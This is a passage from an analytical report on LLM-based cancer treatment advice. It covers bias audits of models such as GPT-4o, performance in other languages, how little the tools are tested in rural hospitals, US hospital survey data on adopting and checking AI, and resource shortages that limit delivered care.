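Very large audits can detect differences too small to matter to a patient. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* covers 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended slightly more invasive treatment for Black, Asian and Middle Eastern patients than for white patients. The differences were statistically significant, but all were below 0.02 points on the study's scale.

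### Audits in cancer care

The most detailed cancer audit concerns an insurer's decision. In *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4o to act as a medical reviewer at an insurance company with limited resources. The model had to approve one of two ways to rebuild the tongue of a patient who needed surgery for tongue cancer. A free flap uses tissue from the forearm with its own blood supply, and usually gives better speech and swallowing. A skin graft is a simpler and cheaper way to cover the wound.

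The case left out the tumour details a surgeon would use to choose between the operations, so either answer was reasonable. The researchers ran each patient profile 100 times. The table shows selected results.

| Patient | Free flap approved |
|---|---|
| White man, aged 30 | 60% |
| Black man, aged 30 | 30% |
| White patient of high socioeconomic status, aged 30 | 24% |
| Black patient of high socioeconomic status, aged 30 | 57% |
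| Five high-income zip codes | 36–49% |
| Two low-income zip codes in Los Angeles | 46% and 64% |
| Low-income zip code in Stockton | 28% |
| Low-income zip codes in Phillipsville and Miramonte | 23% and 17% |
| Smoker, aged 55 | 18% |
| No tobacco, alcohol or drug use, aged 55 | 43% |

GPT-4o's answers changed with social details, but not consistently. It approved the flap twice as often for the young white man as for the young Black man. When the profile gave socioeconomic status instead of sex, the difference reversed. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model favoured white and Asian patients, but that holds only for some of their profiles. A hospital could not correct such a bias with a simple adjustment, because a small change in wording might reverse it.

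The zip code results are the most relevant to rural care. Patients from the poor Los Angeles areas were approved at least about as often as those from rich suburbs, while patients from Phillipsville and Miramonte, both small communities, were approved much less often. In one answer, GPT-4o's stated reason was that Phillipsville is rural, which "may limit access to highly specialized postoperative care". Remoteness may therefore have counted against patients more than poverty did, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Stockton is a city and its approval rate was also low.

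Wu and colleagues then added the expected size and location of the wound and told the model that a flap would probably give better function. GPT-4o now approved the flap for 98% to 100% of patients in every combination of race, age, sex and socioeconomic status. The rate was still lower for smokers (90%), heavy drinkers (77%) and people who used illegal drugs (60%). Some of that difference could be medical, since smoking slows healing, but GPT-4o had used poor healing as a reason both for and against the flap.

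The added text almost gave the model the answer, so the test cannot show how much the tumour details alone would have helped. But the result fits an older one in Omar and Sorin's review, in which GPT-3.5 showed less social bias when prompts gave more context. A model with few medical facts may rely more on other information about the patient. Rural patients would then be doubly disadvantaged if their doctors' notes were short and their addresses counted against them.

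In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on 84 pairs of questions. One pair asked whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in a lot of pain, who was 30 in one version and 90 in the other. Other pairs varied the patient's ethnicity or diagnosis. Three palliative care doctors compared the answers within each pair, and 26% of their ratings identified bias. Their most common concern was that the model might withhold care from one of the patients.

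The doctors often disagreed about what counted as bias. At least one doctor saw it in 57% of the pairs, but a majority saw it in only 15%. The diagnosis questions compared cancer with illnesses such as dementia and heart failure, with cancer patients as the advantaged group. The results are a reason to check AI advice on end-of-life care, but they do not show how often poor or rural cancer patients would get worse advice.

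Both cancer audits used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Neither tested it on the choice a tumour board makes among surgery, radiotherapy and drugs.

### When a social detail should change the advice

Changing advice to suit a patient's circumstances is sometimes good care. For example, if a woman with early breast cancer lives 150 km from the nearest radiotherapy machine and cannot make the repeated trips needed after a lumpectomy, a mastectomy could be safer for her.

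A good adviser would explain this and ask whether the patient could stay near the centre or have a shorter course of radiotherapy. It would give the same advice to a Black woman and a white woman who lived equally far away. An adviser that recommended a mastectomy because of a rural address, without mentioning the alternative, would be making the choice for her.

A flip rate counts good and bad changes alike. A tool that recommended daily radiotherapy to everyone would have a flip rate of zero and look fair, even though some patients could never follow its advice. A better audit would change race and distance separately, because race alone should not affect the recommendation, while distance could affect the plan. If distance does change the plan, the tool should state the reason and still name the treatment it would recommend if travel were possible.

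*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested three Chinese LLMs on 19 cases. The models recommended referral to another hospital more often for patients who had low incomes, were uninsured or belonged to ethnic minorities. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a possible refusal of treatment. But for a rural patient whose bowel cancer has spread to the liver, referral could be the most useful advice. Whether it helps depends on what the local hospital can do and whether the patient can reach the other hospital.

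*Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans* tested how seven LLMs adapt a plan to a family's circumstances. Plans for rural children mentioned financial access more often, which could help a family prepare for the cost of travel. Their tone was also less empathetic, which has no such justification. The researchers found no difference in how urgently the models ranked the children, but nearly all answers got the top score on that measure, so the test could hardly have detected one.

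### Performance in different languages

LLMs learn mostly from text in English and a few other widely used languages. More than 92% of the training text for GPT-3, an early model, came from English sources. A language with little online text tends to have few medical documents, so models train on fewer examples of how its speakers describe illness and treatment. Models also break words into pieces before processing them, and they often split words in less common languages into more pieces, which can make the meaning harder to learn.

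For the GlobMed-Bench test in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) translated medical questions into 12 languages and gave them to 56 LLMs, with instructions in the same language as each question. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 77% correctly across all the languages. Almost every model did significantly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in the questions' original language.

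Translation could explain part of this gap, because a badly translated question is harder to answer. When the questions were originally in English, results were worse in most other languages, including widely used ones. When they were originally in Spanish, the differences among widely used languages were smaller. But results were much worse in the four African languages in both comparisons, and medical experts had checked samples of the translations, including some in Swahili and Yoruba. A smaller test with 30 open-ended health questions also found differences between languages.

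Extra training can narrow the gap. Yang and colleagues trained small models on medical text in all 12 languages, which raised one model's average accuracy from 44% to 62%. In some African languages, at least one model's accuracy more than tripled, so before the training it had answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly, which is close to guessing on a multiple-choice test. Small models matter here because a hospital can run them on its own computer, as the one in Mainz did.

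These results probably overstate the problem for many doctors. Doctors in Kenya and Nigeria train in English and can use it to describe a case to the AI. The difficulty is greater when a patient explains symptoms in Yoruba, or when a health worker who is less fluent in English, like some doctors in the Indonesian heart study, has to understand the reply. GlobMed-Bench consists mainly of structured questions with fixed answers, and none of its results are specific to cancer treatment, so a model that can choose the right answer in Swahili might still explain a chemotherapy plan badly.

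### Different hospitals and incomplete records

A tool can also do worse in a new hospital even if social labels don't affect its answers. The hospital may use different abbreviations, order fewer tests or treat patients with illnesses that were rare in the tool's training data. Watson's advice for the Chinese patient with both lung cancer and active tuberculosis is an example. Recommending drugs that aren't available locally is a separate problem.

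An incomplete record, such as one without molecular results, can lead to a wrong plan. Suppose 15 of every 100 patients with lung adenocarcinoma have an EGFR mutation, and a tool treats a missing result as a negative one. If 10% of patients at a specialist centre have no result, the tool will overlook 1.5 mutations per 100 patients. At a rural hospital where 40% have no result, the same tool will overlook six per 100, four times as many. Some patients with overlooked mutations could get immunotherapy that is unlikely to help them, instead of a drug that targets the mutation.

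A tool that detected the gap and requested the test would avoid this mistake. But on the benchmark built from NCCN guidelines, even the best model seldom requested the right missing fact. A short note can also leave out facts that nobody would think to test for, such as that the patient had earlier radiotherapy or can no longer climb stairs.

Some evidence on how well LLMs read records from different groups of patients is reassuring. *Assessing Bias in LLM Extracted Real World Data* compared data extracted by an LLM with data extracted by people from the records of patients with metastatic breast cancer. Patients from rural areas died at a 14% higher rate in the LLM's data and a 13% higher rate in the human data. The two datasets also gave similar results for income and race.

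This suggests that researchers can use an LLM to study differences between groups. It is weaker evidence that advice for one patient is safe, because errors in individual records can cancel out in an average. If the LLM wrongly recorded one woman's HER2 result as positive and another's as negative, the group totals would stay the same, but both could get the wrong drug. The LLM could also extract only what a doctor had written down, so the study did not test what happens when a result is missing.

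In a direct test, academic and rural hospitals would use the same tool, and specialists would judge the plans from both. The Ukrainian study included both specialist and rural doctors but did not make this comparison.

### How little rural testing there is

Researchers have rarely tested AI for rural patients, according to two reviews. Husain and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies of AI in cancer care at a distance. None of the four included studies examined algorithmic bias, checked whether a tool worked equally well in different populations, or looked for possible harm in rural settings.

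Only the Greek study of a virtual tumour board was about choosing cancer treatment. Another study predicted whether patients with urgent problems would choose a video consultation, and a third used ChatGPT to write educational material for 20 people with colorectal cancer and 20 caregivers. Encouragingly, disadvantaged participants in the third study logged in about two and a half times as often as the others. This shows interest in the material, but it doesn't show that the material was equally accurate for everyone.

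*Gaps in Artificial Intelligence Research for Rural Health in the United States* covers all of rural health care, not just cancer, and found only 26 studies from 2010 to April 2025. Fourteen were about predictive models, most often for deciding where to send resources, and 12 were about data or research systems. None trained, tested or used generative AI, which includes LLMs, in a rural setting. Half the studies reported a lack of data and analytic resources as a limitation. More studies may have appeared since both searches ended.

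AI tools could be performing worse in rural hospitals without studies showing it, because researchers tend to test them where they can get complete electronic records and specialists to check the answers. The hospitals they leave out probably have less of both, which is a reason to expect more mistakes there. The tools might do better than expected in some rural hospitals, for example because those hospitals send their most complicated patients elsewhere, but this can't be known without testing.

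A good overall result can also hide a poor one for a small group. Suppose a tool gives sound advice to 90% of 950 urban patients and 70% of 50 rural ones. A report that gave only the overall score of 89% would hide the 20-point gap.

Small rural tests can miss harmful advice by chance. If a tool gave harmful advice to 14% of rural patients, a test with 20 of them would find no harmful advice about one time in 20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sound advice from 90% of urban patients to 80% of rural patients, researchers would need about 200 patients in each group. A rural hospital that diagnoses 50 cancers a year would take four years to supply the rural group alone, and by then its AI supplier would probably have replaced the model.

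## Surveys of who has the tools and can check them

No national survey appears to count the hospitals that use AI to advise on cancer treatment. The closest substitute is the American Hospital Association's yearly information technology survey, which covers AI for any purpose and gives an idea of which hospitals get new tools first and which ones test them. Doctors can also use AI assistants on their phones without going through the hospital, but there is much less survey evidence about that.

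### Which hospitals have AI

The association sends its survey to the chief executive of every US hospital, and the head of information technology usually answers it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers about predictive AI, software that estimates a risk or likely outcome from patient data. A hospital counted as a user if the software displayed its results in the electronic records system. About half of hospitals responded in 2024, and the researchers weighted the answers to represent all US hospitals. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, up from 66% in 2023.

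| Type of hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | 77% | 81% |
| Rural | 48% | 56% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 81% | 86% |
| Independent | 31% | 37% |
| Large (about 400 beds or more) | 90% | 96% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 53% | 59% |
| Critical access | 46% | 50% |

Rural hospitals went from 29 points behind urban hospitals to 25 points behind. Independent hospitals stayed about 50 points behind those in health systems.

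Belonging to a hospital system seems to matter more than location. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to the 2025 survey. After adjusting for size, finances and other characteristics, they found that hospitals in systems were 24 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to use predictive AI. Hospitals with records software from Epic, the market leader, were 21 points more likely to use it than those with other software. Otherwise similar urban and rural hospitals did not differ in their use of predictive AI. A rural hospital in a large system may therefore already have predictive AI while an independent hospital nearby has none.

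By 2025, 81% of hospitals used some form of AI, 77% used generative AI, and 69% used predictive AI. The predictive AI figure isn't directly comparable with the 71% in the 2024 analysis, because the questions had changed and hospitals that didn't know whether they used AI were now counted as non-users. The 2024 analysis excluded them.

Most of this software has little to do with choosing a cancer treatment. The most common use in 2025, at 73% of hospitals, was drafting the doctor's note from the audio of a consultation. That year, 41% of hospitals used AI to recommend treatments, but the survey's example of this was finding similar patients and their outcomes, and it had no question about cancer. The adoption figures are therefore only a proxy for access to cancer advice.

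Critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI in 2025, after adjustment, but not significantly less likely to use generative AI. That could be a good sign for LLM treatment advice in small hospitals, but generative AI includes note-taking software, which can work without the complete, well-organised records that a treatment adviser needs.

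### Which hospitals check their tools

Local evaluation means testing a tool on a hospital's own patients before or during use. Hospitals with predictive AI reported how many of their models they had tested on data from the hospital or its health system. McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* that 61% of these hospitals had tested their models for accuracy in 2023 and 44% had tested them for bias. Chang and colleagues report 82% and 74% for 2024, which looks like a large improvement.

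These figures measure different things, though. The 2024 ones include any hospital that had checked even a few of its models, while the 2023 ones appear to include only hospitals that had checked most or all of them. The share that had checked any models barely changed, from 80% to 82% for accuracy and from 73% to 74% for bias. The real improvement was that more hospitals checked most or all of their models:

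| Hospitals that checked most or all models | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users of predictive AI | 63% | 71% | 44% | 57% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% | 47% | 61% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% | 37% | 50% |
| Part of a system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |

Independent hospitals were the least likely to check their predictive AI for accuracy or bias, and they did not improve as other hospitals did. In one year, the gap between independent and system hospitals grew from 22 to 35 percentage points for accuracy checks and from 16 to 31 points for bias checks. Only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 sample used predictive AI, so small year-to-year changes in their rates mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap.

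Expertise is probably one reason. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that build their own models test them more often, because both tasks need similar skills. In 2024, 55% of system hospitals with predictive AI had models they developed themselves, compared with 23% of independents. Paige Nong, who led the 2023 study, warns that rural hospitals often buy "off the shelf" models designed for patients who may be very different from their own.

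The rural figures may also overstate how much testing is done on rural hospitals' own patients. A rural hospital could report a test that its parent system ran, perhaps on patients at a large city hospital. Such a test would not show whether the tool worked for the rural hospital's patients.

Advice about cancer treatment is harder to check than a risk score. A hospital can test a readmission score by seeing which patients come back, but it needs a specialist to judge a treatment plan, and a small cancer programme may not have one. Small programmes also have few patients, so testing takes longer. A rural hospital that would need four years to test a tool alone could do it in six months with seven similar hospitals in its system.

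Cancer programmes seem to do less checking than hospitals as a whole. In 2025, the Association of Cancer Care Centers (ACCC) surveyed 168 staff at US cancer programmes, of whom 46% worked in community programmes and 10% in rural areas. ACCC's *The AI That's Already Here* reports that, among the 90 involved with AI at work, 42% said their organisation formally reviewed tools before clinical use, and only 23% said their organisation evaluated tools for bias or their effect on equity. Some respondents may not have known about checks by other departments, so the true figures could be higher.

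Hospitals that check their predictive models most thoroughly are not always the first to adopt generative AI. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) examined whether hospitals checked their models for accuracy, checked them for bias and monitored them after launch. Among hospitals that did only one of these for most or all of their models, 61% already had generative AI in their records system in 2024, compared with 40% of hospitals that did all three. Another 40% of the hospitals that did all three planned to add it within a year, and they may have been waiting for better evidence. Hospitals that did none of the checks were the least likely to have generative AI, at 28%.

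### What these figures would do to the decision gap

In the earlier example, the decision gap was 15 + 6*s* − 12*c* points, where *s* is the share of patients for whom specialist centres use the tool and *c* is the same share for community settings. The table uses the 2024 survey figures for both, with urban or system hospitals representing specialist centres and rural or independent hospitals representing community settings.

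| Measure | *s* | *c* | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI, urban and rural | 81% | 56% | 13.1 |
| Predictive AI, system and independent | 86% | 37% | 15.7 |
| Generative AI in the records system, urban and rural | 35.5% | 25.4% | 14.1 |
| Generative AI in the records system, system and independent | 38.5% | 16.3% | 15.4 |
| Predictive AI with accuracy checks, urban and rural | 61% | 34% | 14.6 |
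| Predictive AI with accuracy checks, system and independent | 65% | 15% | 17.1 |

The gap between rural and urban hospitals narrows because rural hospitals use AI more than half as often as urban ones. The gap between independent hospitals and those in systems widens because independents use AI less than half as often. The last two rows count only hospitals that had checked most or all of their models for accuracy. If only those hospitals benefited from AI, the gap for independents would grow by about two points.

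In the example, the delivered-care gap narrows only if rural use is more than three-quarters of specialist use. Rural use of predictive AI is about 69% of urban use. At that ratio, the gap would widen slightly, from 34.5 to 34.8 points, although more rural patients would get sound care than before.

These calculations show whether the differences in adoption are large enough to matter under the example's assumptions. They do not estimate the real gap, because hospitals that own an AI tool may not use it for every patient, and few of the tools in the survey give cancer advice. If hospitals used such a tool for only a quarter of their patients, the gap in the rural comparison would be 14.5 points instead of 13.1.

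Urban hospitals are also not the same as specialist centres, and nobody has measured the 15-point starting gap. If 90% of specialist plans and 85% of community plans were sound before the tools were used, the gap would barely change with the rural figures, from 5 points to 4.9, but would widen to 6.2 with the independent hospitals' figures. The result for independent hospitals is more robust because they use the tools so little that the gap widens whether it starts at 15 points or 5.

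### Doctors who use their own assistants

A doctor with a phone can use OpenEvidence, ASCO's guideline tool or a general chatbot without waiting for a hospital to buy anything. If doctors everywhere commonly did this, differences between hospitals would matter less.

Many doctors seem to use such tools, but the largest figures come from companies that benefit from them. OneOncology (2026), a US network of independent cancer practices, stated when announcing a partnership with OpenEvidence that more than half of US haematology and oncology physicians already use the tool. The press release gives no method for this figure. AJMC (2026) reports that OpenEvidence told NBC News it had 650,000 physician users, nearly two-thirds of all US physicians.

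A survey by the American Medical Association (AMA) also suggests that AI is widespread, though its headline figure combines awareness with use. In the AMA's *Physician AI Sentiment Report*, 81% of physicians reported "awareness or use" of AI in their practice in 2026, which might include doctors who had only heard of a colleague's note-taking software. The survey covered 1,692 physicians in many specialties, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*.

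The number of users is also a poor guide to how many patients are affected. AJMC's figures include 27 million encounters in April 2026, or about 42 for each of OpenEvidence's users. If a doctor sees 20 patients on each of 20 working days, or 400 in total, and each encounter concerns a different patient, the tool is used for about one patient in ten. In the example, the decision gap would narrow from 15 points to 12 if doctors in both settings used a tool for half their patients, but only to 14.4 if they used it for a tenth.

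No survey appears to compare how often oncologists in academic, community and rural practice use these assistants, so nobody can tell whether personal use narrows or widens the decision gap. The available surveys give only indirect evidence, most of which suggests that academic oncologists are better placed to use AI for treatment decisions.

In the ACCC survey, academic staff gave about twice as much weight as community staff to better clinical decisions and diagnoses as a reason to adopt AI, while community staff gave more weight to involving patients (*National perspectives on artificial intelligence use in cancer care*). Community practices seem to start by using AI for office work. Caffrey (2026) reports that leaders at a community oncology conference in April 2026 described successes with phone calls, triage and documentation. Most community practices told McKesson, a company that serves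 them, that they were not fully ready for new technology such as AI (HMP Global Learning Network's *McKesson Report Details Key Trends Shaping US Community Oncology Care*).

Academic clinicians may also be better at judging the tools, or at least more confident. In a survey of 204 US oncologists, those in academic practice had about twice the odds of saying they could explain AI models (95% confidence interval, 1.06 to 4.12), according to Oncology Nursing News' *Ethical Issues May Surround Clinician Use of AI in Cancer Care*. The survey did not test their ability to do so.

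In the ACCC survey, 55% of respondents used AI tools that their organisation had not approved. In separate focus groups, clinicians described using AI to draft emails, summarise patients' histories and review the literature before tumour boards. Only 14% of survey respondents had received formal AI training for their role, and 21% were not at all confident that they could judge whether an AI system was useful in cancer care.

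A rural surgeon who works alone may have nobody to catch an unapproved chatbot's mistake, and the hospital may not know that AI influenced the plan. The ACCC survey included only about 17 rural respondents, too few to show whether unapproved use is more common in rural areas.

Doctors may not choose the most accurate assistant either. Bagla et al. (2026) found that hospitalists, doctors who care for patients on hospital wards, preferred a tool made for medicine, but specialists in the German breast cancer study nearly always ranked ChatGPT's answers above those of two medical tools. Doctors need test results to know whether a tool is safer, because a medical label and a list of references can make it seem safer even when it isn't.

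### Price and access

Rural doctors can usually afford a second opinion from an AI. Price is a much smaller obstacle than it was with Watson, which cost hospitals $200 to $1,000 per patient. ACCC notes that many of the tools cancer staff use are free. OpenEvidence, for example, was free to verified US health professionals in 2025 and earned money from advertising. Running the LLM in the Kenyan trial cost four cents per patient.

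The free version may still be harder to use well. OneOncology's partnership will build OpenEvidence into some software its practices already use, and the companies expect to connect it later to patients' genomic data and trial matching. An independent rural doctor may have to open a separate website and describe each patient from memory or notes. At Penda, clinicians often went without the AI's advice when they had to press a button to get it.

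Huang, Williams and Helle (2025) warn in *Artificial intelligence in rural health care*, a policy paper for the National Rural Health Association, that limited access to approved tools can push rural users towards consumer AI that does not comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A careful doctor using such a tool would have to remove details that could identify the patient, and the advice could get worse if that also meant leaving out a scan report or part of the patient's history.

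Huang and colleagues also point to slow broadband, old computers and a shortage of technical staff. A text question needs little bandwidth, so slow internet may not stop a doctor from using a chatbot. The shortage of technical staff is a bigger problem for a tool that has to read the hospital's records.

### Funding and rules

The largest new source of money for rural hospitals is the Rural Health Transformation Program, a $50 billion federal fund that Congress created in 2025. Richwine and colleagues suggest it could help critical access hospitals and other rural providers build the capacity to use AI. The National Rural Health Association wants states to align the fund with new technology and preparation for AI. How much the fund helps cancer patients will depend on what the states buy. If they follow the usual pattern, much of the AI money will go to note-taking software, which may give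 busy doctors more time but will not directly improve treatment plans.

Paying for shared testing might do more good. If two specialists each spent 15 minutes on each of an AI's plans for 200 rural patients, the review would take 100 hours. A small hospital could hardly arrange that, but a state could easily fund it. Every rural hospital in the state with similar patients and records could use the results, and the state could repeat the test when the supplier changed the model.

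The association supports AI in rural care but wants much stricter rules. Huang and colleagues argue that rural hospitals often cannot evaluate products thoroughly, so the federal government should set mandatory standards for developing, testing and marketing AI medical devices. They want incentives for companies to test their tools in rural and low-resource populations, and clearer rules on who is responsible when a tool contributes to harm. They also want Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, to pay for services that use AI.

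One of their proposals would make public funding for AI systems conditional on following national and state guidelines, sharing data and showing evidence that the systems work. This could backfire, because large health systems already have staff who could produce that evidence, but an independent hospital that could not afford the paperwork might lose the funding. The proposal would be fairer if the company selling the tool had to supply most of the evidence, including results from rural hospitals.

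Existing rules leave much of the checking to the doctor. The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 US law, exempts some decision support software from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must, among other conditions, let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations so they do not have to rely mainly on the software. Huang and colleagues add that the FDA's guidance on AI in medical devices is not binding.

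That exemption makes sense for a breast cancer specialist, who can read the cited trial and notice that it covered different patients. Kang, the Korean surgeon who used Watson, did that. A family doctor given the same citation might not be able to tell whether it supported the advice.

Some states have added their own protections. According to Huang and colleagues, California bars insurers from relying on AI alone when reviewing whether care is necessary and requires a licensed physician to make the final decision. Under such a rule, a model like the one in the tongue cancer audit could not by itself refuse a free flap because the patient lived in a remote town, but the physician would still need to notice that the patient's address had influenced the recommendation. Huang and colleagues found that few state laws explicitly account for rural shortages of health care staff and infrastructure.

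## Resource shortages that advice cannot solve

A sound plan helps a patient only if someone can carry it out. Suppose a rural hospital uses an AI tool for the woman with stage III lung cancer, and the tool recommends what a good tumour board would have chosen: test the tumour for EGFR and ALK changes, give chemotherapy and immunotherapy, then operate. The plan could still fail at six points.

### From plan to treatment

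A patient's tumour sample first has to reach a laboratory that can test it. *AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer* (Popescu, Jidveian-Popescu and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 patients at a Bucharest hospital that keeps its records on paper. Of the 21 with non-small cell lung cancer, eight had no molecular results when doctors chose their treatment, and two of those eight also lacked a definite tissue diagnosis. An AI tool can help by reminding the doctor to order a test, but each additional test gives the laboratory more work. Scans can also be hard to get. *Implementing Remote Radiotherapy Planning to Increase Patient Flow* reports that patients at a public hospital in Johannesburg waited up to seven months for an MRI and that technical failures often interrupted CT scanning.

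In the Lithuanian registry study, 45% of rural lung cancer patients had surgery, compared with 56% of urban ones. Better advice helps if the local doctor had not realised that a surgeon could remove the tumour, but not if there is no thoracic surgeon within reach.

The hospital also has to obtain the drugs, and someone has to pay for them. In Duke's survey of rural clinicians, 60% named cost or insurance as a reason patients did not get a matched drug. A tool can suggest a cheaper alternative or help the doctor write to the insurer. But a more up-to-date tool could more often recommend drugs that patients can't get, because the newest drugs tend to be the most expensive.

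If surgery is impossible, she will need radiotherapy. About nine in ten patients who need it in low-income countries do not get it, nor do six in ten in middle-income countries, according to King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026). Advice can help some patients avoid unnecessary radiotherapy, but it cannot supply the machines needed to treat the others.

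Chemotherapy can leave patients vulnerable to infections that kill within days, so patients also need trained nurses and emergency staff who recognise a dangerous fever. Only 61 of the 135 US critical access hospitals in the 2023 survey offered any cancer treatment. Decision support could help a local doctor a great deal in treating the fever, but it would add to the nurses' work if it led doctors to give more patients chemotherapy.

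Finally, she has to make the journey, often many times. Rural patients in Alberta travelled a median of 148 km for a PET-CT scan. Video appointments can replace some visits, but rural patients may use them less. Husain and colleagues describe a study of 1,403 online urgent care visits in which the odds of choosing video were about twice as high for urban patients as for rural patients. A tool could help more by proposing a plan with fewer visits, such as a shorter course of radiotherapy.

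Small losses at each step add up. If each of the six steps works for 99% of patients, 94% get through all of them (0.99⁶), compared with 74% if each step works for 95%.

### The effect on delivered care

To approximate those totals, suppose that specialist centres carry out 95% of their sound plans and community settings carry out 75%. The earlier example used lower rates of 90% and 60%. As before, 85% of specialist plans and 70% of community plans are sound without a tool, and the tool corrects 40% of the unsound ones.

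| | Sound care, specialist | Sound care, community | Decision gap | Delivered-care gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 80.8% | 52.5% | 15.0 | 28.3 |
| Everyone uses the tool | 86.5% | 61.5% | 9.0 | 25.0 |
| No tool, but community settings carry out 85% of sound plans | 80.8% | 59.5% | 15.0 | 21.3 |
| Both changes | 86.5% | 69.7% | 9.0 | 16.8 |

The tool cuts the decision gap by 40% but the delivered-care gap by only 12%. Even so, it gives sound care to nine more community patients in every 100, compared with seven more when community settings carry out 85% of their plans instead of 75%. Better delivery narrows the delivered-care gap more than the tool does, but only because it doesn't also benefit specialist centres.

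Better advice and better delivery also increase each other's benefit. Nine more patients per 100 receive sound care with the tool when community settings carry out 75% of sound plans, and 10.2 more do when they carry out 85%.

If *s* and *c* are again the shares of patients for whom specialist and community settings use the tool, then:

delivered-care gap = 0.95(85 + 6*s*) − 0.75(70 + 12*c*) = 28.25 + 5.7*s* − 9*c*

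The gap narrows only if community use is more than 63% of specialist use. If use matched the 2024 survey figures for predictive AI, the gap would narrow slightly between urban and rural hospitals, to 27.8 points, and widen between hospitals in health systems and independent ones, to 29.8 points.

This assumes that the corrected plans are as easy to carry out as the rest. They may be harder, because a correction often means a newer drug or a referral to a distant surgeon. If community settings could carry out only half of the corrected plans, universal use of the tool would leave the delivered-care gap almost unchanged, at about 28 points.

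### Alerts that need nurses

Some AI tools create work even when they are right. In a US pilot by Daly and colleagues, 100 high-risk patients were asked to report their symptoms every day. Severe symptoms triggered an alert, and Husain and colleagues report that 93% of the patients triggered at least one. Over six months, patients submitted 56% of their daily reports, or about 1,700 reports a month.

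Two nurses and a nurse practitioner ran the programme full time and covered 12 hours a day. If the programme did reduce the need for acute care, the nurses were essential, because an alert about vomiting or fever helps only if someone calls the patient, changes a drug or arranges a visit.

A small hospital could not cut the programme's staffing in proportion to its patient numbers, because covering 12 hours a day, seven days a week takes 84 hours of work a week, or just over two full-time jobs, however few patients there are. A hospital with 20 such patients would need more than three times as many staff per patient as the pilot. Doctors with few patients in the pilot found that the programme gave them too much information and made care more fragmented, while those with more patients valued it.

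Patients also needed equipment. *Analysis of a Remote Monitoring Program for Symptoms Among Adults With Cancer*, a later report on monitoring at Memorial Sloan Kettering, notes that the programme accepted only people with a smartphone, tablet or computer. Five small hospitals could solve much of the staffing problem by sharing one nursing team, but a patient with a dangerous fever would still need a local emergency department.

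### Longer queues at referral centres

Better advice could also move a shortage from one hospital to another. Suppose a referral centre can operate on 20 patients a week and receives 19 suitable referrals. AI tools help rural doctors find two more suitable patients each week. The centre treats 20 patients instead of 19, and its queue grows by one a week. After a year, 52 people are waiting, and each new patient waits about two and a half weeks longer.

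One more patient a week gets an operation, but everyone waits longer. The delay may also be greater for rural patients. If the centre books patients in the order their records are completed, a city patient who can have a scan this week will get a place before a rural patient who has to wait a month for a scan.

Recommendations for further tests could cause similar delays. In the Aachen study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended them far more often than the board did. At a hospital with a seven-month wait for an MRI, that many extra tests could delay treatment both for patients who don't need another scan and for those who do.

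A good tool can also shorten queues by sparing patients unnecessary treatment. In the Ankara study, Gemini with guidelines seldom recommended chemotherapy for patients the board had decided only to monitor, while MedGemma without guidelines recommended it for more than half of them. A generalist who tends to overtreat could therefore free up nurses and infusion chairs by following Gemini, whereas MedGemma's recommendations would add to the demand for both.

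The studies of AI advice on cancer treatment did not measure waiting times at referral centres, so nobody knows which effect is larger. It probably depends on the service, because extra referrals do little harm where a surgeon has free operating time and the most harm where the queue is already growing.

### Guidelines for hospitals with fewer resources

A resource-stratified guideline gives different recommendations according to what a hospital or country can provide. The Breast Health Global Initiative developed the idea at meetings that began in 2002, and describes four levels of resources: basic, limited, enhanced and maximal. *Reply to B.O. Anderson et al* gives surgery as an example of care at the basic level and tamoxifen, a cheap hormone drug for breast cancer, as an example of care at the limited level.

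NCCN later adapted its own guidelines in a similar way. Members of its expert panels assigned each recommendation to a resource level, and outside experts with experience at those levels reviewed the result. The levels are Basic, Core and Enhanced, with the full guideline above them.

Experts from 12 African countries then worked with NCCN and the American Cancer Society on versions for sub-Saharan Africa, known as the Harmonized Guidelines. NCCN had published 46 of them by August 2020 (Anderson, 2020, *NCCN Harmonized Guidelines for Sub-Saharan Africa*). *Attitude, Perceived Barriers, and Challenges Toward Implementing Resource-Appropriate Guidelines for Hematologic Malignancies* reports that 13 countries have endorsed them.

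Anderson, who led the breast health initiative, rejects the criticism that such guidelines lower the standard of care. He argues that they show a health system what to build first, and that governments waste money when they buy equipment without the infrastructure to run it. His argument is convincing for a health ministry planning a cancer service, but for an individual patient, a lower level of care is acceptable only if she cannot reach a higher one.

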